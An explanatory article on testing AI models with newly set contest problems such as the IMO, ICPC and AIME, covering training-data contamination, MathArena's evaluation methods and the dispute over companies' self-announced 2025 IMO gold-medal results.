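# Newly set human contests as tests of AI ability

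## How the contests work and what contamination is

Contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), for school students, and the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, set new problems every time they run. AI laboratories, academic researchers and journalists now use those problems to test AI systems, chiefly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. New problems are useful because a model cannot have memorised the answer to a question first published after its training ended. Language models learn from a large part of the public web, which includes old exam papers and their solutions, so a high score on an old paper may come from recall rather than reasoning.

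Researchers call the problem with old papers contamination, which means that test problems, their solutions or close variants are in a model's training data, so its score partly reflects memory. The copy need not look like the original. For example, a test question might have the answer 3/8, while the training data contain the same question in Chinese, reworded to ask for the sum of the numerator and denominator, with the answer 11. A model that has learned the Chinese version has most of what it needs to answer the English one, but a filter that searches for matching strings of words would find almost nothing in common. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on two language models, describes Chinese versions of problems from MATH-500, a widely used set of mathematics questions, in material gathered for training. Some had the final question altered in this way. The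 developers removed the copies they found.

Copies of test questions get into training data by several routes. Web crawlers pick up the files of a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with known answers), as well as blog posts and teaching materials that repeat its problems. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also lists the question-and-answer sets that developers use in later stages of training, and developers who deliberately include test items to climb a leaderboard. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a project that tests models on new mathematics contests, also counts cases where a developer tries several versions of a model and keeps the one that scores best on a test. This fits the model to the test even though the model never sees a test problem. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models,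 experiments found that training on masked or altered test items raised scores almost as much as training on clean examples.

It is hard to show afterwards that a model is free of contamination. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method reliable across all types of contamination and model access, and concludes that testers can rarely rule contamination out. That seems right for questions that have been public for years. It applies much less to a question published recently on a known date, because the tester can compare dates instead of searching the training data.

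The other date is the model's knowledge cutoff, after which its training data contains little or nothing. If the cutoff falls in March and the contest in July, the contest problems were not in the data. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a coding test that draws new problems from three programming sites and records each problem's release date, so that a tester can compare it with a model's cutoff. This protection is temporary. Copies of a new test spread quickly through repositories and forums, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out, and the next model's cutoff will probably fall after those copies appear.

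A new problem can also resemble an old one, because organisers who set a problem afresh can't promise that nobody had the same idea before. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for the 2025 problems of two American contests. They found similar problems already online for 8 of the 30 in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination and 1 of the 30 in the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. Most of the contest problems with a match were easier ones, and they did not change the overall results.

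### The International Mathematical Olympiad

Each country sends up to six school students to the IMO. Under the IMO's *General Regulations*, they sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems to solve in four and a half hours. They may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but no books, calculators or computers. They write out full solutions, usually proofs, in their own language. Each solution earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so a perfect score is 42.

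Every participating country except the host may propose up to six problems, with solutions, for each IMO. No other competition may have used these problems or received them as suggestions. The 2022 olympiad drew 193 proposals. A committee appointed by the host cuts each year's proposals to a shortlist of about 30, and the Jury, which consists of the leaders of all the national teams and a chair, picks the final six. In 2026 the leaders received the shortlist on 10 July, five days before the first paper. During those days, more than a hundred adults knew the candidate problems and had students about to compete. The regulations therefore bar leaders from any contact with contestants or deputy leaders until the second paper is over, except in emergencies. Leaders must also tell the Jury if they know that a shortlisted problem is familiar to their team. The unused problems stay confidential until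 the end of the following year's IMO.

This arrangement is better for testing AI than most benchmarks, because the text of the problems should not be on the web before the exam. Its weakness is that an old problem could be used if nobody in the room recognises it.

The IMO calls grading "coordination". It starts before the exam with a marking scheme for each problem, which sets how many points each kind of partial progress or gap is worth. The host recruits a group of coordinators for each problem, led by a Problem Captain. *IMO 2024 and 2025*, by Evan Chen, an olympiad coach who blogs as vEnhance (2025), describes the work from the coordinators' side. They first try the problem themselves. Then, before seeing any scripts, they list the ways students might solve or half-solve it and assign points to the milestones. The Jury approves all the schemes before the contest. Chen's problem in 2024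 was to find the fewest attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a grid of hidden monsters. The first draft of its scheme took nearly a whole day. The scheme gave one point for the idea that settles the easier of two cases and one point for an idea needed in the harder case, and most scripts scored 0, 1 or 7.

After the exam, the leader and deputy leader of each country read their own students' scripts, and the coordinators read the same scripts independently. In 2024 Chen read from about three in the afternoon until one in the morning. Normally two coordinators then meet two representatives of the country, who translate where necessary. The leaders make the best honest case for their students, while the coordinators try to hold every country to the same standard. When they agree on a score, both sides sign it. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to the Problem Captain, then to the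 Chief Coordinator, and finally to the Jury, which sets the score. No dispute reached the Jury in 2024. Because the host country chooses the coordinators, the leaders of the country that proposed the problem coordinate the host's students instead.

Marking schemes don't cover every case. In 2025 Chen's group spent a long time arguing over a deduction that, as far as Chen could tell, no student made, but had no ready rule for a student whose construction was correct except for one wrong value. The scheme was also harsh, and Chen several times had to fetch the Problem Captain to assure a leader that it was that strict. Marking schemes are technically internal documents, Chen thinks, so anyone outside the IMO who wants to grade a proof to the same standard has to guess at the rules.

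The Jury awards medals last, normally to no more than half of the contestants. Gold, silver and bronze are given in a ratio of about 1:2:3, so roughly one student in twelve gets gold. The boundaries depend on that year's scores. In 2026 they were 29 points for gold, 23 for silver and 16 for bronze, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026); a year earlier the bronze boundary had been 19. A single point can decide a medal. Of the six British students in 2026, one finished exactly on the gold boundary and three finished on 22, one point short of silver.

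### The programming contests and the AIMO prize

At the ICPC World Finals, three students from one university share one computer and have five hours to tackle ten or more problems, each of which they answer with a program. Contest software, which ICPC specifies in its *CCS System Requirements*, runs and judges each submission and calculates the standings. Under the rules of an ICPC-style contest at Chulalongkorn University (2024), the judges compile each program and run it on test data that they prepared in advance. Teams do not see these data. Under ICPC rules, a program is either accepted or rejected, and a rejected program comes back with one of four labels: it failed to compile, crashed, ran too long or gave a wrong answer.

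There is no partial credit, according to the UMich Programming Team's *A Typical ICPC Styled Contest*, so a program that fails one test in a hundred scores nothing. Teams can try again after a rejection. The time for a solved problem is the number of minutes from the start of the contest to the first accepted program, plus 20 minutes for each earlier rejection, except where the program merely failed to compile. A team that solves one problem at minute 30 on its first attempt, and another at minute 100 after two rejections, has a total time of 30 + 100 + 40 = 170 minutes. Teams rank by the number of problems solved and then by the lowest total time. Rejections on a problem that the team never solves add no penalty, which helps a machine that can write many programs quickly. The number of medals is fixed, with gold for places 1 to 4, silver for 5 to 10 and bronze for 11 to 20.

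Codeforces is a website that holds rounds several times a month, most of them two or three hours long. Anyone can enter. Here too, contestants submit programs, which the site runs on hidden tests. The site keeps a rating for every contestant, which rises when they place better than their rating predicted and falls when they place worse. The difference between two people's ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. These ratings are running estimates based on many rounds, unlike the single result an ICPC final gives each year.

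Unlike all of these, the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) prize is a contest only for AI systems, which compete on problems they have not seen.

### Four ways for an AI system to take a contest

A report that an AI system "took" a human contest can describe any of four things, and they support quite different conclusions.

An official entry follows rules that the contest's organisers set, and the organisers grade it. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, another contest for school students, wrote such rules for a separate AI track in 2026 (IOAI, 2026). Entrants receive the tasks when the matching student round begins. People may start a run but may not correct or edit the model's answers, each organisation must declare the tools its model used, and one scoring system marks every entry. The developer of an official entry does not control the conditions or the grading, but official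 status guarantees only what the organisers wrote down and could check. It does not guarantee, for instance, that models and students work at the same time. At the 2026 IMO, technology firms received the problems only after the students had taken the exam and had to submit within a set time, as The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported. People also disagree about what counts as official. After the 2025 IMO, the blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) objected that asking a couple of individual coordinators to check a solution is very different from grading through the IMO's own channels.

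In a run on the same clock, the model starts when the human contestants do, or nearly so, and has the same number of hours. Unless there is a leak, no solutions are public during that time, so this is the best protection against contamination, whatever the model's cutoff. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, describes a run during the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. According to Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, Google DeepMind's system worked remotely on the 2025 ICPC finals, starting ten minutes after the teams and with the same five hours. But equal hours don't limit how many computers the system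 uses or show what the people around it were doing. Lin and Cheng add that the ICPC confirmed the submitted solutions but did not validate the system or the process behind them.

Most independent testing happens after the problems are public. Balunovic and colleagues run models between a few hours and a few days after a contest ends, and their leaderboard marks any model released after the contest. If the developer fixed the model before the contest and the model cannot search the web, the problems are as new to it as they were to the students, and the tester can be someone with no stake in the score. However, a company can change a model on its own servers without telling anyone. The MathArena team concede this but think it unlikely to matter, because training on new data takes much longer than a few days. That is a good argument when the gap is a few days, but not when it is months. A model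 with web search needs no retraining, since it could look up a posted solution. The official graders have also finished their work by then, so for proofs the tester has to supply both the markers and the marking scheme.

To calculate a simulated placing, somebody applies the contest's scoring rules to the problems a system solved and works out where the result would have ranked among the humans. Lin and Cheng did this for their run at the 2025 finals. They also report internal tests on the 2023 and 2024 finals, whose problems were already public. A simulated placing does not guarantee that the problems were new, that the system kept to the time limits or that it had no help from people. Those conditions depend on the run, which may have been live or may have used an old paper. Many of the Codeforces ratings that laboratories publish for their models are simulated in this sense. An IMO "gold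 medal" for a machine is also simulated, even when the grading is sound, because the Jury sets the gold boundary using only the students' scores.

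## The case for testing AI on newly set problems

Supporters of contest testing argue that the organisers have already done the hard parts of building a good exam. The problems are newer than any model released before the contest. Mathematicians and teachers with no stake in AI wrote them to rank students. Thousands of people may sit the same paper, so a tester knows how hard it was and what a strong score looks like. Organisers set a new paper each year, so a leak spoils only one edition.

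Other kinds of test give up at least one of these advantages. Balunovic and colleagues, whose MathArena project is the main example of the approach, object to secret question sets such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, because outsiders can't check the scores and the owners can give access to some companies and not others. Private questions are also expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of questions from experts in many subjects, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributions. Rewriting old problems is cheaper, but the old line of reasoning usually still works, and a model may have learned it. Contest papers cost the tester almost nothing, and everyone can read them after the contest. To limit contamination, Epoch AI, a research group, used only 2025 papers in an analysis of contest results.

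### How MathArena works

Researchers at ETH Zurich and INSAIT, an institute in Sofia, run MathArena. By autumn 2025 they had tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions, paying model providers about $2,000. Four of the competitions require only final answers: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and tournaments at Brown and Carnegie Mellon universities. The fifth, Project Euler, is a website of mathematical puzzles that require programming. The other two are olympiads that require written proofs, which people have to grade.

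The team starts by choosing reputable contests that are still hard for models. It copies the problems from the original source into a standard format and checks them by hand for errors. It then picks models that could achieve the top score overall, the top score among models with public weights, or the best score at their price. The team evaluates each model once per competition, using the settings its developer recommends. It doesn't tune anything, because adjusting a model until its score rises would also leak the test.

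Models can give different answers to the same problem, so each model attempts every problem four times, and its score is the average. To check whether four tries are enough, the team had several models answer each HMMT problem 100 times, split each model's answers into 25 groups with four tries per problem, and scored each group. Each model's 25 scores were close together.

For final-answer problems, the model must put its answer in a marked box. A program converts the answer to an algebraic expression and compares it with the official one, so that √8 and 2√2 count as the same. A language model also judges whether the two answers match, and a person looks at any case where the program and the judge disagree. The team also reviews suspiciously short replies, which may mean that the provider cut the model off, and cases where the program missed a right answer that appears in the reasoning.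 These checks matter because the papers are short. On a 30-problem paper, misreading a correct answer on all four tries would lower a model's score by 3.3 percentage points.

Finally, the team publishes the problems, the code and every model's answers, which has helped to correct mistakes in the testing. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes how a user suspected that a limit of 20 program runs per Project Euler problem was lowering some models' scores. When the team raised the limit to 200, DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%.

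The human results help readers judge the scores. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two of the 2025 contests, both held in February.

| Entrant | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Released before the contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 95.0 | 88.3 | No |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 86.7 | 67.5 | Yes |
| Top 1% of human entrants | 84.4 | 66.8 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 | 41.7 | Yes |
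| GPT-4o | 11.7 | 5.8 | Yes |

Balunovic and colleagues conclude that the best models outperform the top 1% of human participants. All twelve models in their main results beat that mark on HMMT, and ten beat it on AIME. But GPT-5 came out six months after both contests, so its results are not a clean test. OpenAI's o3-mini came out before them. It scored 2.3 points above the human mark on AIME, with a margin of error of about 6 points, and 0.7 points above it on HMMT. The strictly clean evidence therefore shows a model about level with the top 1% of entrants in February 2025, which is still a striking result for a system of that date.

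### Comparing old papers with new ones

A contest that recurs every year can also reveal contamination in its older papers. If the 2024 AIME was online when a model was in training, and the model does much better on it than on the 2025 AIME, the model may have memorised some of the 2024 answers. The 2025 paper might also have been harder, so Balunovic and colleagues use the human results to correct for differences in difficulty.

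Suppose a student who did better than 90% of entrants solved 40% of the 2025 paper, and a student at the same rank a year earlier solved 45% of the 2024 paper (these numbers are invented). A model that solves 40% of the 2025 paper should solve about 45% of the 2024 one. If it solves 60%, the difference in difficulty between the papers doesn't explain the extra 15 points. Comparing students at every rank in this way gives a line that shows the expected 2024 score for each 2025 score.

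On AIME, most models were above the line by 10 to 20 points, or three to six problems out of 30. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the largest gap, beating its expected 2024 score by "nearly 60%". This could mean percentage points or a relative gain. The model solved 33.3% of the 2025 exam, so if the two years' exams were about equally hard, its 2024 score would be above 90% on the first reading and about 53% on the second. The second seems much more likely for a model this weak. The gaps were much smaller on HMMT. The team attributes this to HMMT being less well known, and so less likely to be in training data.

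The method assumes that whatever makes a paper easier for people makes it equally easier for models, which is not always true. *AI Did Well on the 2025 AIME* (2025), a problem-by-problem blog post on the first of that year's two papers, mentions a question with the answer 117. Many students wrote 118 because they counted the point (0, 0) twice, but the models did not make that mistake. Several such traps in a paper would lower the human scores without affecting the models' scores. However, it would take many traps to produce a gap of 10 to 20 points in most of the models.

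The same post, written within days of the exam, found that the leading models did about as well on the new paper as on the 2024 one, and presented this as somewhat reassuring. This is compatible with the later study's finding, because the post compared raw scores for the strongest models on 15 problems, while the study covered many more models and adjusted for difficulty. Most, but not all, of what the good models could do on old papers carried over to the new one.

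*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether models had memorized benchmark problems, which score gaps don't show. It gave models the first part of a problem's text and asked them to continue it. Given the first 60%, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500 and 20% of those in AIME 2024, or six out of 30. It did so for none of the problems in AIME 2025, which came out after the model. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, completed 3.8% of the MATH-500 problems and none from either AIME. Given 80% of the text, both models completed a few of the AIME 2025 problems, presumably because such questions often end in stock phrases. Qwen's exact matches at 60% are hard to explain by anything except memory.

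Memory does not explain every gap between scores on old and new problems. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested a model with a training cutoff of July 2024. The model solved 58.5% of the AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% of those from 2025. The scores differed mostly because the model finished its reasoning on 62.0% of the old problems but only 36.7% of the new ones. When it finished, it was right 90.3% of the time on old problems and every time on new ones. When it did not finish, it still gave the right answer to 6.6% of the old problems and none of the new ones, which looks like partial recall. These answers account for about 2.5 points of the 22-point gap. The paper attributes the rest to harder or less familiar problems. Memory could also have contributed to the rest, because a model that partly remembers a solution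 will probably finish sooner.

*Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) applied the comparison to Vietnam's national school exams and reported a null result, after using the official score distributions to allow for changes in difficulty between 2025 and 2026. The paper warns that this does not prove the 2025 exam papers were absent from training data.

### From contests to research papers

By 2026, few contest problems were still too hard for the best models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026, according to Dekoninck and colleagues, so these contests are saturated, meaning they no longer distinguish between the leading models. The model-testing company Vals AI closed its *AIME* leaderboard to new models in April 2026, with a top score of 98.13%.

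MathArena first responded by looking for harder contest problems. In August 2025 the team searched that year's competitions for problems that four leading models failed on all four attempts, and called the set Apex. At a late stage the set had 24 problems, but half had errors or ambiguities that explained why no model could solve them. The best score on the remaining 12 has since reached 80%. The team also arranged for the official juries of two university contests to grade model proofs. MathArena has since retired all its contest tests, citing saturation and contamination.

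Their replacements use new research papers. ArXivMath turns results from the past month's papers into questions, each with a single final answer. In the August 2026 edition, 25 of the 57 questions came from papers that had settled an open problem. Each edition drops out of the active set after three months. In BrokenArXiv, a model is told to prove a claim that a new paper has shown to be false, and it gets full marks only if it points out that the claim is false. In ArXivLean, which appears every three months, the model has to write a formal proof that a computer can check.

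Models have also improved quickly here. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 80.6% on the questions active in autumn 2026, while the team estimates that GPT-5 would score just under 20%. ArXivLean is the hardest of the three, with a best score of 47.2%.

ArXivMath still offers a regular supply of new problems, but it lacks two advantages of human contests. No group of people has sat these questions, so there is no top 1% to compare with. A language model also drafts the questions and the MathArena team reviews them, so they do not come from outside examiners. To test whether this favours some models, the team had three different models each draft 65 questions. The solvers ranked in the same order on all three sets. Across 28 models, ArXivMath scores also correlate at 0.95 with scores on the hardest part of FrontierMath, which human experts wrote. These results are good evidence that the ranking is sound, but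 they do not show how the models compare with people.

### How far new problems rule out contamination

Balunovic and colleagues write that testing models as soon as problems appear will "effectively eliminate the risk of contamination". This is nearly true for exact copies of the problems, if the model predates them, but less true for similar problems that were already online.

The doubts began within days of the 2025 AIME. After the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos reported finding similar problems on the web, Rute (2025) started a discussion, *AIME 2025 and data contamination*, among mathematicians who use the proof-checking language Lean. The MathArena team's search later found the eight AIME matches described earlier. The match for Problem 1 is almost exact. The problem was to find the sum of all number bases b greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97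 means 9b + 7, and someone had already asked on the website Quora when b + 7 divides 9b + 7.

The solution starts by rewriting 9b + 7 as 9(b + 7) − 56. Then b + 7 must divide 56, and since b is greater than 9, b + 7 can only be 28 or 56. The bases are therefore 21 and 49, and the answer is their sum, 70. A model could reach this by recalling the Quora page, which would be memorising an answer. It could also have learned from many other divisibility problems that subtracting a multiple of the divisor leaves a plain number to factorise. That would be learning a genre of problem, and it would work even if the Quora page had never existed.

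The eight matches hardly affect the scores of strong models. GPT-5 missed an average of 1.5 of the 30 AIME problems. Even if all its misses were among the 22 problems without a match, it would still have solved 93% of them. GPT-4o solved only about 3.5 problems, so the eight matches could in principle account for its whole score. Near-duplicates are therefore a serious concern mainly when a weak model does surprisingly well on a new contest.

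Joseph Myers, who has served on the committee that selects IMO problems, defended new contests in the same discussion. The committee tries to reject known problems, and in 2019 it dropped some that had appeared in journals in the 1930s and 1940s. Some still get through, and Myers names one each from 2004, 2007 and 2018 that later turned out to be known. In Myers's view this gives a model no unfair advantage, because a student who knew the solution could also write it out for full marks. The argument is right about fairness but weaker about measurement. As Myers says, few if any contestants are likely to know a problem that the committee and the Jury both failed to recognize. A model trained on a large part of the web is more likely to have seen it.

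A model released after a contest may recall the answers instead of working them out. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, answered two AIME 2025 problems correctly using about 10 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for each, too few for any hidden reasoning. On the problems in the same positions in AIME 2026, it used 755 and 1,627 tokens. Two problems are a tiny sample, and Moon calls the contrast "retrieval-like" without claiming proof, but it is what we would expect if the model had recalled the 2025 answers.

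Defenders reply that a tester can mark such models, as MathArena does, or leave them out, though leaving them out can leave few results. *ScienceArena* (2026), which applies the same approach to physics and chemistry olympiads, could identify only one narrow case among its 2025 results where the model clearly came first. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in June 2025, scored just above the gold-medal mark in the theory papers of both international olympiads that July. The paper adds that even release before the exam would not prove the material was absent from training, and that a published release date doesn't establish which version of a model a provider was running.

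MathArena also replies that the effect seems small in practice. Dekoninck and colleagues report that models "almost always" score about the same on editions from before and after their release, but they don't give a figure. One model in their results, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, looks like an exception. It scored about 64% on the August and September editions of ArXivMath and 46% on the October one, while the other four models in the same comparison fell by at most 7 points between September and October. The margins of error overlap, so the drop could be due to chance or the mix of questions, but contamination would produce the same pattern.

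Web access during a run is easier to deal with. MathArena's models now work on a local computer with mathematical software and no internet connection, so they can't look up the source paper. This makes the test less like ordinary use, where a mathematician would let the model search.

### Training on decades of similar problems

None of these precautions affects what a model learned from older contests, whose problems are now standard training material. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) compared 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026 with DAPO, a public set of mathematics problems for training models, and found 53 in both. Removing the problems that overlapped with the study's training and validation data left only two of the 30 from 2022 and four of the 30 from 2023, but all 60 from 2024 and 2025.

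Practice of this sort raises scores even on tests written after the practice material was collected. *Seirênes* (2026), which describes a method of training models to reason despite distracting text, used collections of older problems, including DAPO. The training raised one model's score on AIME 2026 from 5.3% to 17.8%. The original model dated from September 2024, and the paper reasonably concludes that memorised answers are unlikely to explain the gain. MathArena's team used its own question-writing process to produce nearly 6,000 questions from old research papers, then trained a small model on them. On new editions, the model gained 2.8 points on ArXivMath and 10.6 on a true-or-false version of BrokenArXiv. Neither experiment shows how much of the gain comes from better reasoning and how much from familiarity with the type of question.

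In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its data. They looked for what they call semantic duplicates, meaning items in different words that would teach a model to solve a given test problem. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in a Codeforces test set. The usual filters for removing test questions from training data caught only about 11% of the duplicates, even when combined. These were old Codeforces problems, so the 76% figure doesn't show how common duplicates would be for a brand-new round.

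The team then trained models on rewritten versions of half the questions in a benchmark and tested them on the other half. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, training on duplicates at the rate they occur naturally raised scores on the unseen half by 10 to 11 points. Training on text with a similar topic had almost no effect. Most of the gains didn't carry over to related benchmarks, so the models had apparently learned the genre and not a general skill. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker, because Olmo 3 scored only 28% on the benchmark related to MuSR, where guessing would give about 24%, and a test that hard might not have shown a real improvement. MuSR's puzzles probably resemble one another more than olympiad problems do, so the effect on a new contest could be smaller. Still, this is the most direct measurement of the genre effect so far, and 10 points is about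 the size of the smaller gaps between AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

Training AI systems on past problems can be defended on the grounds that students practise on past papers too. Myers argues that much of problem solving consists of spotting similarities to ideas seen before and working out how to combine them. A system can also do well without past solutions. According to Myers, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved a 2024 IMO problem without training on any such solutions, although a human solver might have recalled a useful idea from a 2005 problem.

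This is a good answer to the charge of cheating. A model that solves a new problem with a familiar technique has still solved it. Memorised answers also can't explain most of o3-mini's 86.7% on AIME 2025, since the model came out before the exam and only eight of the 30 problems had a known match online. But AIME problems are a narrow type of problem. *AI Did Well on the 2025 AIME* found that most of them needed one or two standard ideas and a lot of careful calculation, and that models often worked through long coordinate calculations where a good student would look for a shortcut. Comparing models' scores with students' can also mislead, since the top-scoring students had practised on far fewer problems than the models had.

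## The case against self-announced results: the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

New problems prevent a model from reciting old answers, but its developer can still choose the test conditions, hire the markers and withhold bad scores. A self-announced result is a score that a developer publishes after arranging the grading itself. Three companies announced gold-medal scores for the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). OpenAI had arranged its own grading, Google DeepMind had the IMO's cooperation, and Harmonic, an American start-up, published proofs that a computer can check. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, and several IMO markers argued that such scores mean little unless somebody outside the company sets the rules beforehand. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medallist, made part of the same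 argument.

### Warnings before the exam

Buzzard and Joseph Myers set out most of the objections on 28 June, more than two weeks before the first exam paper, in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025), an online discussion among users of the proof-checking language Lean. Myers wanted the coordinators who had marked the students' scripts on a problem to mark the AI's script too. He also wanted a system that made several attempts to choose which one to submit, rather than have its developers generate 100 and pick the best. Because the IMO's marking schemes aren't public, he added, any company that wanted a proper assessment should have contacted the organisers some time ago.

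A calculation with invented numbers shows how much choosing among attempts can raise a score. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of five problems on any one try. With one try at each, it solves all five about once in 400 exams. With ten independent tries at each, and a perfect judge who always spots a correct proof, it solves all five 87% of the time. A model that can do this judging itself has a valuable ability, but if its developers do the judging, part of the score belongs to them. A mathematician writing in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* thought even self-selection made the comparison with students unfair, because it resembles several students working separately and handing in only their best solution.

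Systems that write their proofs in Lean avoid arguments over marking because a computer checks the proof, but somebody first has to translate the question into Lean. Buzzard pointed out that a team could try several translations until it found one its system could handle. He had emailed the organisers to suggest an official Lean version but got no reply. Nobody knew which companies would take part, or which would stay silent if they did badly, and Buzzard was "a bit nervous about possible chaos".

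### From the exams to the announcements

The students sat their papers on 15 and 16 July. For the first time, the IMO had invited some AI companies to a fringe event, where they presented their work to the students. Those companies also tested unreleased models on the problems in private, while OpenAI worked separately. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with the project's three core researchers, Noam Brown recalls waiting for the students to finish and the problems to appear online. The team then gave the problems to an experimental model at about one in the morning.

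One marker later raised three concerns about this arrangement in an online comment: no agreement or rules governed the companies' participation, nobody had explained what official certification would involve, and a company could hide a score of zero, whereas the IMO publishes every contestant's marks. The IMO asked the cooperating companies to hold their results until 28 July, according to a Reuters report carried by GDN Online.

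In a statement for the closing day, 19 July, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, welcomed the progress of AI models but warned that the IMO "cannot validate the methods". It could not tell how much computing power a company had used, whether people had helped or whether anyone could reproduce the results. Dolinar added that a correct proof is valid whether a student or a machine produced it. He was evidently talking about the companies that had cooperated, since the statement refers to an event "later this morning" and OpenAI did not publish until about six that evening, local time. People have nevertheless quoted the warning as a verdict on OpenAI.

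OpenAI announced 35 points out of 42 that evening, and Google DeepMind announced the same score on 21 July. Both systems solved Problems 1 to 5 and failed on Problem 6.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| System | Experimental language model, working in ordinary language | Advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, working in ordinary language |
| Time allowed | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | "Within the 4.5-hour competition time limit" |
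| Tools and help | No tools or internet | No tools or internet, but a collection of worked solutions and some general hints |
| Graders | Three former IMO medallists hired by OpenAI | IMO coordinators, according to the company |
| Published | Proofs of Problems 1 to 5 | Proofs of Problems 1 to 5 |

The change from a year earlier was large. Google DeepMind's 2024 systems scored 28 points, enough for silver, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). Experts had to translate the 2024 problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the systems then ran for two to three days.

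Two other companies reported results from systems that write proofs in Lean. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, announced a silver-medal score of 30 points. Its system proved four problems and part of another within three days, and finished a fifth proof later. Harmonic waited until 28 July to announce a gold-medal score, with proofs of five problems. Both companies published their Lean files, so anyone with the software can check them.

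For these two entries, Buzzard's worry about translation matters more than the marking. Myers (2025) published a Lean version of all six problems on 16 July in *IMO 2025 problem statements*, and argued that teams which didn't agree on a common version would deserve criticism for avoiding comparison. Five of the six problems asked for a value as well as a proof. Questions in tests of Lean systems often include the correct value, which leaves only the proof to find. Doing the same in a translation would make an IMO problem considerably easier.

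### The quarrel over timing

The first complaint was about manners. Myers spoke to the IMO's secretary general, Ria van Huffel, at the closing party on 19 July, and had permission to pass on the general feeling among the Jury and coordinators that it was "rude and inappropriate" to announce AI results so close to the contest, when attention should be on the students. The coordinators generally thought companies should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony. *IMO 2025*, written by a marker, complained that OpenAI announced its result within an hour of the students receiving their medals, and that press coverage then concentrated on the machines. In *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (Asher, 2025), another discussion among Lean users, Buzzard called it "quite distasteful" to announce while everyone else was waiting.

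In a blog post, Willison (2025) quotes both companies' accounts. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote that the IMO's board had asked all AI laboratories to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received due recognition. Brown wrote that OpenAI had spoken to a board member, who asked it to wait until after the award ceremony. OpenAI did so, and according to Brown nobody asked it to wait longer.

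Both accounts can be true. According to one report, the cooperating companies agreed to the date of 28 July at meetings with IMO officials on 16 July, which OpenAI did not attend. That agreement could easily have gone unmentioned in a conversation with one board member, whom Brown does not name. Dolinar told Reuters that the IMO let the cooperating companies publish on Monday 21 July instead, so Google DeepMind also announced a week early, though with permission.

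The companies' supporters and critics also disagree about why OpenAI was outside the arrangement. Brown says the IMO emailed about two months before the contest to offer a version in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and says the IMO never offered it an ordinary-language option. In *gdm claims gold medal* (Thaman, 2025), Junyan Xu replied that Google DeepMind had cooperated without using Lean. OpenAI could at least have asked, as Myers advised in June.

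Minutes from the IOI (2025), which runs the school informatics olympiad, record a committee member citing the "immense backlash" at the IMO as a warning. The complaints there concerned transparency, advance notice and keeping the focus on students. An early announcement doesn't change whether a proof is correct, so the timing matters for judging what the models could do only because it may have hurried the grading.

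### Who marked the proofs

According to *IMO 2025*, the grading was hurried. At the dinner after the closing ceremony, employees of another AI company brought laptops to markers and asked them to grade its model's solutions on the spot. A second marker describes the same thing and says it was nothing like real coordination. Neither names the company.

Whether Google DeepMind's score was official is harder to settle. Luong and Lockhart write that IMO coordinators graded and certified the solutions "using the same criteria as for student solutions". They also quote Dolinar, who confirms the 35 points and says that graders found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. *IMO 2025*, published the next day, calls such claims misrepresentations "at best", on the grounds that consulting a couple of markers is not official grading. Luong and Lockhart don't say how many coordinators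 read the scripts or whether they used the marking schemes. If a few individual coordinators checked the proofs, as *IMO 2025* implies, this was much less than full coordination, but the checkers still knew the problems and did not work for the company.

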